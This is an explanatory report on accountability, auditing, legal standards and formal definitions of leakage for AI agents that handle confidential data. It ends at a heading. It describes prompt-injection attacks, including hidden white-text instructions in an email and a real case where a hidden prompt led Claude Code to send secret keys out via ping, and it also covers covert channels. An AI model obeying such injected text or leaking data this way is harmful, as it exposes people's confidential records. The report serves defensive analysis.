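# Accountability and assurance for AI agents that handle confidential data: can any system be leak-proof?

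## What it means to let an AI agent work on confidential data

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as databases, file stores and email as it goes. Organisations have begun to give agents access to customer records, contracts and medical reports, and the authority to act on them. Giving that authority is called delegation, which also covers any authority the agent passes on to other agents. Whoever approves such an agent has to show auditors, regulators and customers that the data stays with the people entitled to it, and that someone is accountable when it does not. Here, a leak means any flow of confidential information to someone not permitted to have it, whether the agent states it outright or the recipient infers it from what they observe.

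Official advice is currently against most use of AI agents on confidential data. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This guidance is not law, but an organisation that uses agents on sensitive data departs from it and needs to justify doing so.

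In a hypothetical example, an insurer's agent reads incoming emails, opens the claim files they concern and sends replies, completing one million tasks a year. The emails are untrusted, since anyone who knows the address can send one. The files are confidential and contain diagnoses, bank details and fraud investigators' notes. The agent would be far easier to secure if it could not read strangers' emails, or could not open the files, or could not reply, but it would then be no use to the insurer.

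### How an agent works

Suppose a claimant emails her insurer to ask when it will pay for her hip operation. Ordinary software around the model combines the insurer's standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may call, and the claimant's email into one text. This text goes into the context window, which is the text the model can process at one time. The model processes it as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and produces new tokens one after another. In this case, the new tokens form a request to open the claim file with a given number.

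The model can only request a file. Software outside it parses the request, runs it against the claims database and appends the file's contents to the context. The model then runs again over the longer text and produces its next request, perhaps to send a reply with a payment date. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it. Many agents also keep a memory that carries text from one task into later ones, and some start sub-agents for parts of the job.

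Much of what follows depends on two features of this loop. The first is that the model receives instructions and data together. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) studies the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It points out that tool descriptions, retrieved documents and tool outputs all reach the model in the same natural language as the instructions meant to govern it, so any of them can act as a control signal. The second feature is that a request becomes an action only when software carries it out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources. A check at that boundary can refuse a request regardless of what caused the model to produce it.

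### How it differs from a program and from an employee

A conventional claims system does what its developers programmed it to do. If a web page displays a payment date, the same code fetches the same field whatever the customer types, and a tester can go through the cases. The system's permissions can therefore be set in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an Android app's developer picks from a fixed set of permissions and the user approves them at installation, which works because the app has a fixed set of jobs. An agent gets its job in natural language, and the job can change while the agent is doing it, so the access it needs can change too.

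The insurer is in a somewhat better position because its agent does one kind of work with a handful of tools, so the insurer can write much of the policy in advance. But it cannot specify in advance which files a particular email justifies opening. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that identical-looking prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding context varies. A single passed test is therefore only a sample of the agent's behaviour, whereas it would be close to proof that the payment-date page works.

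The comparison with an employee also fails in other ways. Like an agent, a claims clerk uses judgment in handling confidential files and reads letters from strangers. But the clerk knows that a stranger's letter is not an order from the manager, has signed a contract, and can lose the job. The insurer can also ask the clerk afterwards what happened and expect the answer to have some relation to the cause. None of this carries over reliably to a model, and the joint guidance accepts that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Errors can also spread further, because a phrase that misleads the model once may well mislead it again across a million tasks, whereas a gullible clerk affects only the files that clerk handles.

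The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) holds that people remain responsible for the decision to deploy an AI agent, the access they grant it, the safeguards and the consequences, as Security.NL's *Brits NCSC* reported in May 2026. Before an agent handles real data, the NCSC wants organisations to settle who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

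Prompt injection happens when an agent's model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In the insurer's case, an attacker might send an ordinary query about a claim and add a line in white type at the bottom asking the agent to include another claimant's file in the reply. The attacker cannot access the claims database, but the agent can, and it receives the line in the same context as the insurer's own instructions.

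Attacks of this kind have worked against real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An attacker could hide a prompt in a code file that told the agent to read secret keys from the developer's machine and then run `ping`, a harmless-looking network command, on an address containing the keys. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not for `ping`.

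Security engineers have called this general pattern the "confused deputy" problem since the 1980s. A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone less privileged tricks into using its authority for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term with a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a statistics file. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

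According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its home directory and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. No single line of code was at fault. His remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a capability the user gave it, so a user without one for the billing file could not damage that file.

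An agent resembles the compiler in Hardy's story, where it is unclear whose authority the program is exercising. With a language model, however, it is unclear what the principal wanted, according to *Silent Egress* (2026). The insurer's agent acts for the insurer whether it opens the right file or the wrong one, and it has to work out from a mass of text which file the insurer meant. Capabilities still help, since an agent holding a token for only the sender's own file cannot open anyone else's, but then something other than the model has to decide which token to issue.

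### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this problem might not be solved as earlier ones were (the Centre does not publish most surnames). SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program pastes whatever a user types into its query, for instance a request for all claims where the surname is the text in the form. A user who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early, so the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. That text adds a condition that is always true, and the database returns every claim.

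Parameterised queries are a proper remedy for SQL injection. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the user's text separately as a value. The database engine never interprets that value as a command, whatever it contains, because the engine already treats commands and values as different kinds of thing.

No such remedy is available for a language model. In David C's account, the model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and instructions and data are both tokens. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark untrusted passages, or run a detector over the input, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate instructions from data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and reducing the likelihood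 and impact of attacks. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is intolerable.

Other security researchers agree that current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws the same contrast with operating systems, which can mark areas of memory so that the processor will not execute what is stored there. David C's prediction is weaker, since he mostly writes that there is "a good chance" of no full remedy, though at one point he says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated. The argument supports the cautious wording, because it shows that today's models come with no guarantee but does not rule out a future design with a real boundary. It also does not show how often an attack will succeed.

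The evidence so far is consistent with a pessimistic view but does not settle the matter. A review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), finds that existing defences only partly reduce the risk, and cautions that the studies of these defences use different agents, attacks and measures of success. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if a model separates instructions from data only most of the time, an attacker can run an automated search for the inputs on which it fails, so partial success protects less than it seems to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the explicit conjecture that a persistent attacker will always defeat defences inside the model.

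This argument concerns the model and leaves open what a system built around a confusable model can guarantee. David C puts most weight on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the agent can do. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, likewise warns against relying solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework. David C passes on a simple rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the insurer applied this rule strictly, its agent could open nothing that the sender of the email could not see. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the person who proposed the rule conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

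The NCSC's argument does not imply that every agent system must leak. Even if a model accepts an injected instruction to send a file, it cannot do so if the surrounding software blocks the transfer. Nor would curing prompt injection stop every leak. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes attacks in which the model never treats data as a command. A sender can falsely claim in an email to be the claimant's solicitor. The email contains no injected instruction, and the agent has to read and assess it to do its job. A model can also attach the wrong file when no attacker is involved.

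### Accountability, auditability and assurance

If some risk remains, somebody has to answer for it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email for a human operator. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The paper defines accountability as the ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence.

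They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. That seems right, but an auditable system is not necessarily accountable. The insurer could keep a flawless record of every step and still have no rule about which disclosures count as violations, or nobody responsible for them. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) say in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, that accountability presupposes a definition of a breach. They also explain why the responsible party is hard to find. One deployed agent may combine a model, an orchestration layer, a retrieval system and third-party tools, all from different suppliers, and a supervisor may see only the final output when the error occurred several steps earlier.

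Assurance is evidence that justifies a stated degree of confidence that a system meets its security requirements, and the insurer needs it before anything has gone wrong. Assurance and auditability can each exist without the other. An agent may leak every week and log every leak in full, while another may never have leaked but have kept no records that would show this. Assurance also becomes outdated as operators update agents, reconfigure them and connect them to new tools, so Jenkins and colleagues ask when certification can be done once and when it has to be continuous.

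### Three readings of "leak-proof"

Assurance needs a definite claim to support, and "leak-proof" can express three quite different ones.

Taken literally, "leak-proof" means that no confidential information reaches an unauthorised person by any route. This includes information they could infer, as well as information sent in attachments or quoted text. For example, if an insurer's agent replies within a minute to most claimants but after a day to those under investigation for fraud, the delay reveals the investigation even though the text of the reply contains nothing confidential.

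A narrower claim is that nothing leaks by the routes in a stated model. The insurer might list the recipients, text and attachments of outgoing emails, and every other network connection the agent can open, and then show that software checks each of them against a policy. Engineers can hope to prove a claim like this, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the guarantee depends on the stated policy, on the enforcing software working correctly, and on every relevant action passing through that software. A policy can also fail to match what its owner intended, and verifying the match is still an open research problem. The claim covers only the listed routes, so if timing is not on the list, a delay that reveals an investigation would not violate it.

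The remaining possibility is a limit on the rate of leaks. Suppose the insurer accepts at most one leak in 100,000 tasks (again an invented figure). At a million tasks a year, that allows ten leaks, each of which may expose somebody's medical history. The rate also depends on who writes the emails. A rate measured on ordinary correspondence is a poor guide to the rate when an attacker tries variations until one works and then sends that one repeatedly.

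These claims are not interchangeable. An agent could satisfy a proof about outgoing email and still exceed the permitted leak rate through a route that nobody listed, and an agent with a very low measured rate might have no proof behind it. A supplier who promises the insurer a leak-proof agent without specifying the routes or the rate has, on paper, made the literal claim.

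## What security standards and laws require

None of the main security laws and standards requires the insurer to make that literal claim. Most require protection in proportion to the risk, and evidence that the protection exists and works. Regulators enforce some of them directly, while others bind the insurer only because a customer or card company has written them into a contract. Several of the texts specific to AI agents are still drafts.

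### Data protection, health and financial law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the insurer if it operates in the European Union or sells policies to people there. Article 32 requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk", which the insurer determines by weighing the state of the art, the cost of the available measures, the kind of data and the harm a breach could do to the people concerned. The required level is higher for data such as diagnoses and fraud notes. It also rises as security engineering improves, since a protection that was experimental when the insurer approved its agent may be the state of the art two years later.

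The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and some on the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The insurer is the controller here, and a supplier that runs the agent or hosts its model is normally a processor. The agent is neither, because only people and organisations can hold these roles, so the insurer keeps all its legal duties when it delegates work to the agent.

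Under Article 28, the insurer may use only suppliers ("processors") that offer "sufficient guarantees" of appropriate protection. Its contract must require the processor to act only on documented instructions, submit to audits, and bring in further processors only with the insurer's authorisation and on the same terms. A company that sells claims agents may rent its model from one firm and its servers from another, so these terms have to bind both. The rule on documented instructions predates prompt injection and is hard to apply to it. When an agent follows an instruction that an attacker hid in an email, it processes data on a stranger's instruction, although nobody at the supplier chose to do so.

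Article 32 has a similar rule for staff. The insurer must make sure that anyone under its authority who can access personal data uses it only as instructed. The rule covers only natural persons, so it applies to a claims clerk but not to the agent. The insurer's general duty to take appropriate measures covers the agent instead.

The GDPR requires the insurer to be able to demonstrate compliance but does not prescribe a particular form of proof. In practice, the insurer needs a written risk assessment, the supplier contracts, and records of its tests and how it responded to failures. Before processing health data on a large scale, it must also carry out a formal data protection impact assessment.

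The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a leak does not by itself prove a violation of Article 32 of the GDPR. The case arose after attackers broke into Bulgaria's revenue agency and data on more than six million people appeared online. The court held that national judges must examine the security measures themselves, because the GDPR is not meant to eliminate the risk of breaches. But it put the burden of proof on the controller, so a controller with sound measures could still lose if it kept poor records of them.

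In the United States, health insurers are subject to the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Car and life insurers generally are not, even if their files contain the same diagnoses. A health insurer must assess the risks to its electronic health information accurately and thoroughly, then reduce them to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. The rule suits agents better than the GDPR in one respect, because it limits access to persons "or software programs" with access rights. The insurer therefore has to decide what rights the agent should have. It must also have mechanisms to record and examine activity in systems that hold health information, and must keep its compliance documents for six years. A supplier that handles the data becomes a "business associate", which needs a contract and is directly subject to the rule.

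Some of the rule's specifications are "addressable", meaning an insurer can use an equivalent measure if it documents why. In January 2025 the US health department proposed removing most of this flexibility, so anyone approving an agent should check which version is in force.

EU insurers, apart from the smallest, must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Under DORA, insurers must maintain "high standards" of confidentiality and limit access to what approved functions need. They must test regularly and keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. The insurer stays fully responsible even when a supplier runs the agent. Supervisors judge compliance from the insurer's risk framework, its test results and the register.

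### Audit reports and certificates

Customers rarely inspect a supplier's systems themselves. They ask for an independent auditor's report, often a SOC 2 report if the supplier is an American technology company. For this report, an accounting firm examines whether the supplier's controls meet criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every SOC 2 examination covers security, but the supplier chooses whether to add confidentiality.

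In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. Since an agent can behave differently from one run to the next, a Type 1 report on it is weak evidence.

The access criteria require the company to grant access according to people's roles, taking into account least privilege (no more access than the job needs), and to restrict the transmission of information to authorised users and processes. The monitoring criteria require it to watch for anomalies and work out whether they are security events. The confidentiality criteria require it to identify confidential information, look after it, and eventually dispose of it. Each criterion refers to the company's own objectives, so the company's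 promises to customers largely determine how much protection the auditor looks for.

The auditor's opinion provides "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence that the controls met the company's commitments. This confidence is not a leak rate, so a company cannot infer from a clean report that its agent leaks less than once in 100,000 tasks.

The SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022, before companies deployed agents like the insurer's. That edition has no criterion specific to language models or agents. This matters because an agent that sends a file to an attacker uses its own valid account, so checking that every account is properly authorised would not reveal the problem. The criterion on transmission could catch it, but only if the company has defined a control over who may receive which data. SOC 2 also requires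 control over software changes, but the company and its auditor have to decide whether that includes an edit to the agent's standing instructions or a new model version that the supplier introduces without notice.

An auditor may still ask about prompt injection or add outside criteria to the examination, but this depends on the firm's own practice, so two firms could examine the same agent quite differently.

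The insurer will more often read its agent supplier's SOC 2 report than obtain its own. That report may exclude the supplier's subcontractors, including the company that hosts the model. It also lists controls that the insurer, as the customer, must operate for the supplier's controls to be effective. If the insurer has to decide which files the agent may open, a clean report on the supplier gives no evidence about whether that access is properly limited, which is the insurer's main concern.

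ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is an international standard for managing information security, and an accredited body can certify a company against it. The company assesses its risks, decides how to treat each one, and compares the controls it has chosen with the 93 in the standard's Annex A. It must justify leaving any of them out. Annex A includes controls on restricting access, preventing data leakage and keeping logs. The leakage control requires preventive measures on any system that processes, stores or transmits sensitive information, but doesn't specify how effective they must be.

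Whoever owns a risk must then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is what remains after the controls are in place. The standard therefore does not require all risk to be eliminated. Its introduction describes the aim as confidence that risks are "adequately managed". Auditors return every year to examine the risk assessment, the list of chosen controls and a sample of records. The certificate covers the management system and may extend to only one office or product, so a customer has to read the scope to find out whether it includes the agent.

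ISO/IEC 42001:2023 applies much the same method to AI. A company seeking certification has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and divide responsibilities between itself and its suppliers. It also has to decide when each system logs events, which must be at least whenever the system is in use. These requirements fill some of the gaps ISO 27001 leaves for an agent, particularly on responsibility. But ISO 42001 adds little on confidentiality and, like ISO 27001, sets no leakage threshold.

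Companies that take card payments agree in their contracts with banks and card networks to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It is more prescriptive than the ISO standards. It applies least privilege to software accounts as well as people and requires companies to keep logs for a year. Depending on its size, a company shows compliance with an assessor's report or a self-assessment.

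### NIST's catalogue of controls

The most specific text for someone designing an agent's limits is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies have to use it, and other organisations may adopt it or take on its controls by contract. Assessors gather evidence by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the mechanisms.

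Control AC-4, on information flow, regulates where information can travel, as opposed to who may access it. The insurer's agent needs this kind of limit because it may legitimately open a claim file but could then send the contents somewhere they shouldn't go. Under AC-4 an organisation can label information and destinations, then respond to any flow that its policy does not explicitly allow. In NIST's example, a document labelled Secret may go to a destination labelled Secret, but a Top Secret document may not. An organisation can also tag a set of personal data to forbid combining it with certain other sets. AC-4 also applies to the traffic that computers use to look up addresses, which carried stolen keys in the `ping` attack on Claude Code.

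Emails are hard to control in this way. NIST classes written language as unstructured data, and it is difficult to write rules about how sensitive such data is. One optional addition to AC-4 provides for human review when software cannot decide whether a flow should be allowed. Another restricts transfers to fully specified formats. The insurer could use such a format for a reply containing only a claim number and a payment date, but not for a letter that the model composes freely. Most of AC-4's stronger options are also intended for specialised products that connect separate security domains, and ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities.

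Three other controls apply to agents. AC-6 requires least privilege for users and for processes acting on their behalf, which include agents. AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for one, performed specified actions. SC-31 requires an organisation to look for covert channels (routes that carry information but were not meant to) and estimate how much information they can carry. NIST's optional additions to SC-31 cover testing whether the channels are exploitable, limiting their maximum capacity, and measuring their capacity in the operational environment. The insurer could analyse the delay that reveals a fraud investigation in this way, but SC-31 does not require it to close every channel it finds.

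Many of the controls in NIST's catalogue have blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-4, for example, requires an organisation to enforce "organization-defined information flow control policies", so NIST specifies the kind of protection while the organisation decides how much. An insurer could comply with AC-4 by enforcing a policy that lets its agent email any file to any claimant.

NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting selections of controls for systems where a security failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* includes AC-4 in two of them, the moderate and high baselines according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. AC-6 is also in both, and AU-10 is only in the high baseline. SC-31 is in none, so an organisation can meet even the high baseline without ever having looked for covert channels.

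| Instrument | Standing | What it demands for an agent | Evidence | Level of protection in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 28 and 32 | EU law | Appropriate security measures; binding contracts with suppliers that handle personal data | Risk and impact assessments, contracts, test records | "a level of security appropriate to the risk" |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US law for health insurers and their suppliers | Access only for people and programs with rights; records of activity | Risk analysis, policies, activity records | "reasonable and appropriate" |
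| DORA | EU law for financial firms | Access only for approved functions; testing; control of technology suppliers | Risk framework, test results, register of contracts | "high standards" of confidentiality |
| PCI DSS | Contract with banks and card networks | Least privilege for people and software; logs; no stored card security codes | Assessor's report or self-assessment | "a baseline of technical and operational requirements" |
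| SOC 2 | Auditor's report, voluntary or under a contract | Restricted access and transmission; monitoring; care of confidential information | Auditor's opinion on the design of controls (Type 1), or on design and operation (Type 2) | "reasonable assurance" |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Certifiable standard | Treatment of each risk; controls on access, leakage and logging, unless the company justifies an omission | Risk assessment, list of controls, sampled records | risks "adequately managed" |
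| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Certifiable standard | Impact assessment; division of responsibilities; event logs during use | Impact assessments, records of the management system | No fixed level; the company sets its own risk criteria |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies; otherwise by choice or contract | Control of information flows; least privilege; attributable actions; covert channel analysis | Documents, interviews, tests | "organization-defined" policies |

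### Prohibitions that come close to zero leakage

None of these standards and laws requires a leak rate of zero, although a few provisions sound as if they do. The HIPAA Security Rule requires a health insurer to "ensure the confidentiality" of all the electronic health information it holds, which would be an absolute duty if it stood alone. But the same section refers to "reasonably anticipated" threats and lets the insurer take account of its size, its technical capabilities and the cost of the measures.

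An American appeals court also rejected the absolute reading in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021). The cancer centre had lost two unencrypted memory sticks with patient data, and a thief had taken an unencrypted laptop. The court threw out a penalty of about $4.3 million, partly because the rule required a mechanism for encryption, which the centre had, but not "bulletproof" protection of every system.

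Similarly, DORA requires financial firms to use technology that prevents breaches of confidentiality, but the same paragraph requires only that the solutions be appropriate under the law's general principle of proportionality.

HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule is stricter. It forbids any use or disclosure of health information that it does not permit. It makes an exception for incidental by-products of a permitted disclosure, such as a conversation overheard in a waiting room, if reasonable safeguards exist. Sending one claimant's file to another would not normally qualify. The insurer could therefore build an agent that satisfies the Security Rule and still violate the Privacy Rule each time the agent sends a file to the wrong person.

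Laws on professional secrecy can be just as categorical. Section 203 of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence for staff of private health, accident and life insurers to disclose a customer's secrets without authority. But the offence requires intent, so an accidental leak by an AI agent would not normally make anyone guilty.

PCI DSS contains the absolute ban that is easiest to test. Once the card issuer has authorised a payment, a merchant may not store the card's security code, even in encrypted form. Suppose a claimant pays an overdue premium by emailing her card details to an AI agent. The code enters the agent's context window, and the software around the model may copy it into the agent's memory and logs. Deleting the code from the payment system leaves those copies in place, and any one of them breaks the rule. However, the ban covers only the storage of a small class of data.

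These prohibitions all make a particular act unlawful without requiring the insurer to prove beforehand that the act cannot happen.

### Rules and drafts written for AI

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, explicitly requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise dangerous situations and monitor the system in operation. Suppliers and the organisations that use the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 12 does not require a system like the insurer's to record every prompt or tool call, so its logs could comply without containing enough detail to reconstruct a leak.

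These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the new date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

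The logging duties may never apply to the claims agent. In insurance, Annex III covers AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, and the agent only answers letters about claims. If the insurer later let it use what it reads to recommend premiums for health policies, the duties would probably apply.

The United States has no equivalent rule, but NIST has begun several projects on agents. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, NIST promised research, guidelines and "further deliverables" over the following months. The initiative supports industry-developed standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST describes the planned guidelines as voluntary.

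NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which invited comments until March 2026, gives some idea of their content. NIST asked how to measure an agent's security, how to constrain and monitor its access, and where existing cybersecurity methods might fall short. The request covered both prompt injection and models that do harm without an attacker. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a parallel project on agent identity, which will end in a practice guide, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

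NIST's planned control overlays would be more directly useful to an auditor. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to a particular technology. NIST's project page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". On 20 October 2026, the page still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases.

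In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) put both kinds of agent system into the last of five volumes and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The outline deals with predictive AI, such as a program that screens job applications. Its overlay would extend least privilege, for example, by having an organisation define the minimum access rights for models and data pipelines as well as for users. NIST assumes that organisations applying the overlays already have the moderate baseline, which includes AC-4.

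The outline also lists controls that the predictive AI overlay might contain. The list includes prevention of data exfiltration but not AU-10 or SC-31. NIST calls the list incomplete, and the volume on agents may well differ. If that volume followed the same pattern, an organisation could apply it in full without examining covert channels. The overlays will also be optional, since NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

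Other NIST work is at a similarly early stage or has a different audience. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft that organizes AI security advice under the headings of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. NIST also plans to revise its incident response guidance and may expand its log management guidance to cover the evidence investigators need from AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In October 2026, NIST and two other federal agencies published ten finished practices for incidents in which agents evade their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these are voluntary and meant for developers who train and evaluate frontier models. They therefore do not cover a company in the insurer's position.

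An auditor who examines the insurer's agent in late 2026 therefore has no finished NIST agent overlay to test it against, and has to work out what a general requirement means for this agent.

### From a clause to an auditor's sample

Suppose the insurer also administers claims for employers, who want a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers the agent. Criterion CC6.7 requires the insurer to restrict the transmission of information to authorised users and processes. It does not specify a technique, so the insurer has to define its own control. It places a gateway, ordinary software that the model cannot override, between the agent and the mail server. The gateway sends a reply only to the address recorded on the claim and blocks attachments from any other claim.

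The auditor first considers whether this control, if it works, would satisfy the criterion. That depends largely on who can change the recorded address. If the agent may update it whenever a claimant asks, an attacker can have the address changed and then request the file, and the gateway will approve the delivery because the address matches. In that case, the insurer needs a separate control, such as a confirmation sent to the old address.

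The auditor next gathers evidence from the reporting period, say six months with 500,000 replies (invented figures). The auditor inspects the gateway's settings, then watches it handle one test message to a wrong address and another with an attachment from the wrong claim. The auditor also picks a sample from the list of all changes to the gateway's code and rules, and traces each change to an approval and a test. Next, the auditor checks a sample of blocked messages to see whether staff looked into them. Finally, the auditor compares the gateway's count of outgoing replies with the mail server's. If the mail server sent more, some replies bypassed the gateway, and the evidence about the gateway doesn't cover them.

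Auditors commonly test an automated control once for each kind of case, because they reason that the same software with the same settings will treat the next case identically. Two test messages can therefore be enough for 500,000 replies, provided there is evidence that the software and settings did not change. This reasoning holds for the gateway, but not for a control that is only an instruction telling the model not to reveal other people's data.

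To test a control of that kind, the auditor would have to read actual replies. Audit samples are small, commonly 25 to 60 items for a manual control that operates many times a day. If the auditor read 60 randomly chosen replies and found no leak, the true share of leaking replies could still be almost 5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or about 24,000 of the 500,000.

The gateway is much better evidence than that, but only for addresses and attachments, because it does not check the wording of a letter. If the agent wrote to the right claimant but quoted a sentence from somebody else's medical report, the gateway would let the letter through, and the auditor would have no exception to record.

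## What zero leakage would mean and when it can be reached

Even with its gateway, the insurer could leak confidential information through the wording or timing of a letter. To decide how much leakage to accept, it first needs an exact definition of zero leakage and a way to measure leakage. Computer scientists worked out much of this for shared computers and military systems, decades before language models existed.

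### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and has already stopped the program from reading anything else. The program could still do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. Bad work leaves wrong results, which the customer can use to claim compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

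Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious. The program can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It can also encode data in its bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the bill's format would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. Lampson thought cutting the leak to zero would need much stronger measures.

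A program can also leak data without sending a message. Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. A program that can only read a file can then signal a 1 by holding it open and a 0 by closing it, and the owner reads the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. A program can instead vary its load on the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Other users' activity makes this signal noisy, but codes from information theory can still get the data through reliably unless the effect is exactly zero.

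The insurer's agent can leak data in similar ways. Its memory can carry one claimant's details into another claimant's task. If the model's supplier charges by the amount of text processed, the bill also shows roughly how long the files were.

Lampson's simplest solution was a program that keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. This would prevent leaks, but he called it "quite impractical", because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak. He therefore let a confined program call others if they were also confined or were trusted not to leak. Every tool and sub-agent that the insurer's agent calls therefore needs the same restrictions as the agent, unless the insurer has grounds to trust it. The customer would determine what the program could transmit through bills and system load, and the operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program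 down or adding pointless disk accesses.

This works only if the designer has found every channel. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone could do so rigorously in even a moderately complex system, and said his examples covered the full range he could think of. He also expected enforcement to take a lot of resources. A customer who could tolerate some leakage might instead limit how much information the covert channels could carry.

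### Noninterference

Noninterference is a more general definition that does not depend on a list of channels. A system has it if changing the secret changes nothing that an unauthorised observer can see. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the idea for machines whose behaviour involves no chance. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says that one security domain, such as a group of users, does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other sees afterwards.

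Applying the definition means comparing what an observer sees when a program runs twice with the same public input but different secrets. Suppose a claimant asks whether the insurer has received her form, and the secret is whether investigators suspect her of fraud. One program always replies "We have received your form." Another sends suspects that same reply but tells everyone else "We have received your form and will pay within ten days." The second program fails because changing the secret changes its reply, even though neither reply mentions fraud.

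The sentence "We have received your form" is harmless if the first program writes it and revealing if the second does. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a letter alone whether it leaks, because that depends on what the program would have written if the secret had been different. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that outlawing particular behaviours cannot capture security properties of this kind. A filter that searches letters for forbidden content can catch many leaks, but a clean result does not establish noninterference.

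The insurer's model generates text partly at random, so its replies can differ even when the secret stays the same. The test must therefore check whether every possible reply is exactly as likely with one secret as with another. Sampling replies can reveal a difference in these probabilities but can never confirm that they are exactly equal, so researchers who want noninterference for an agent try to prove it about the software around the model.

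### What an observer learns when a program stops

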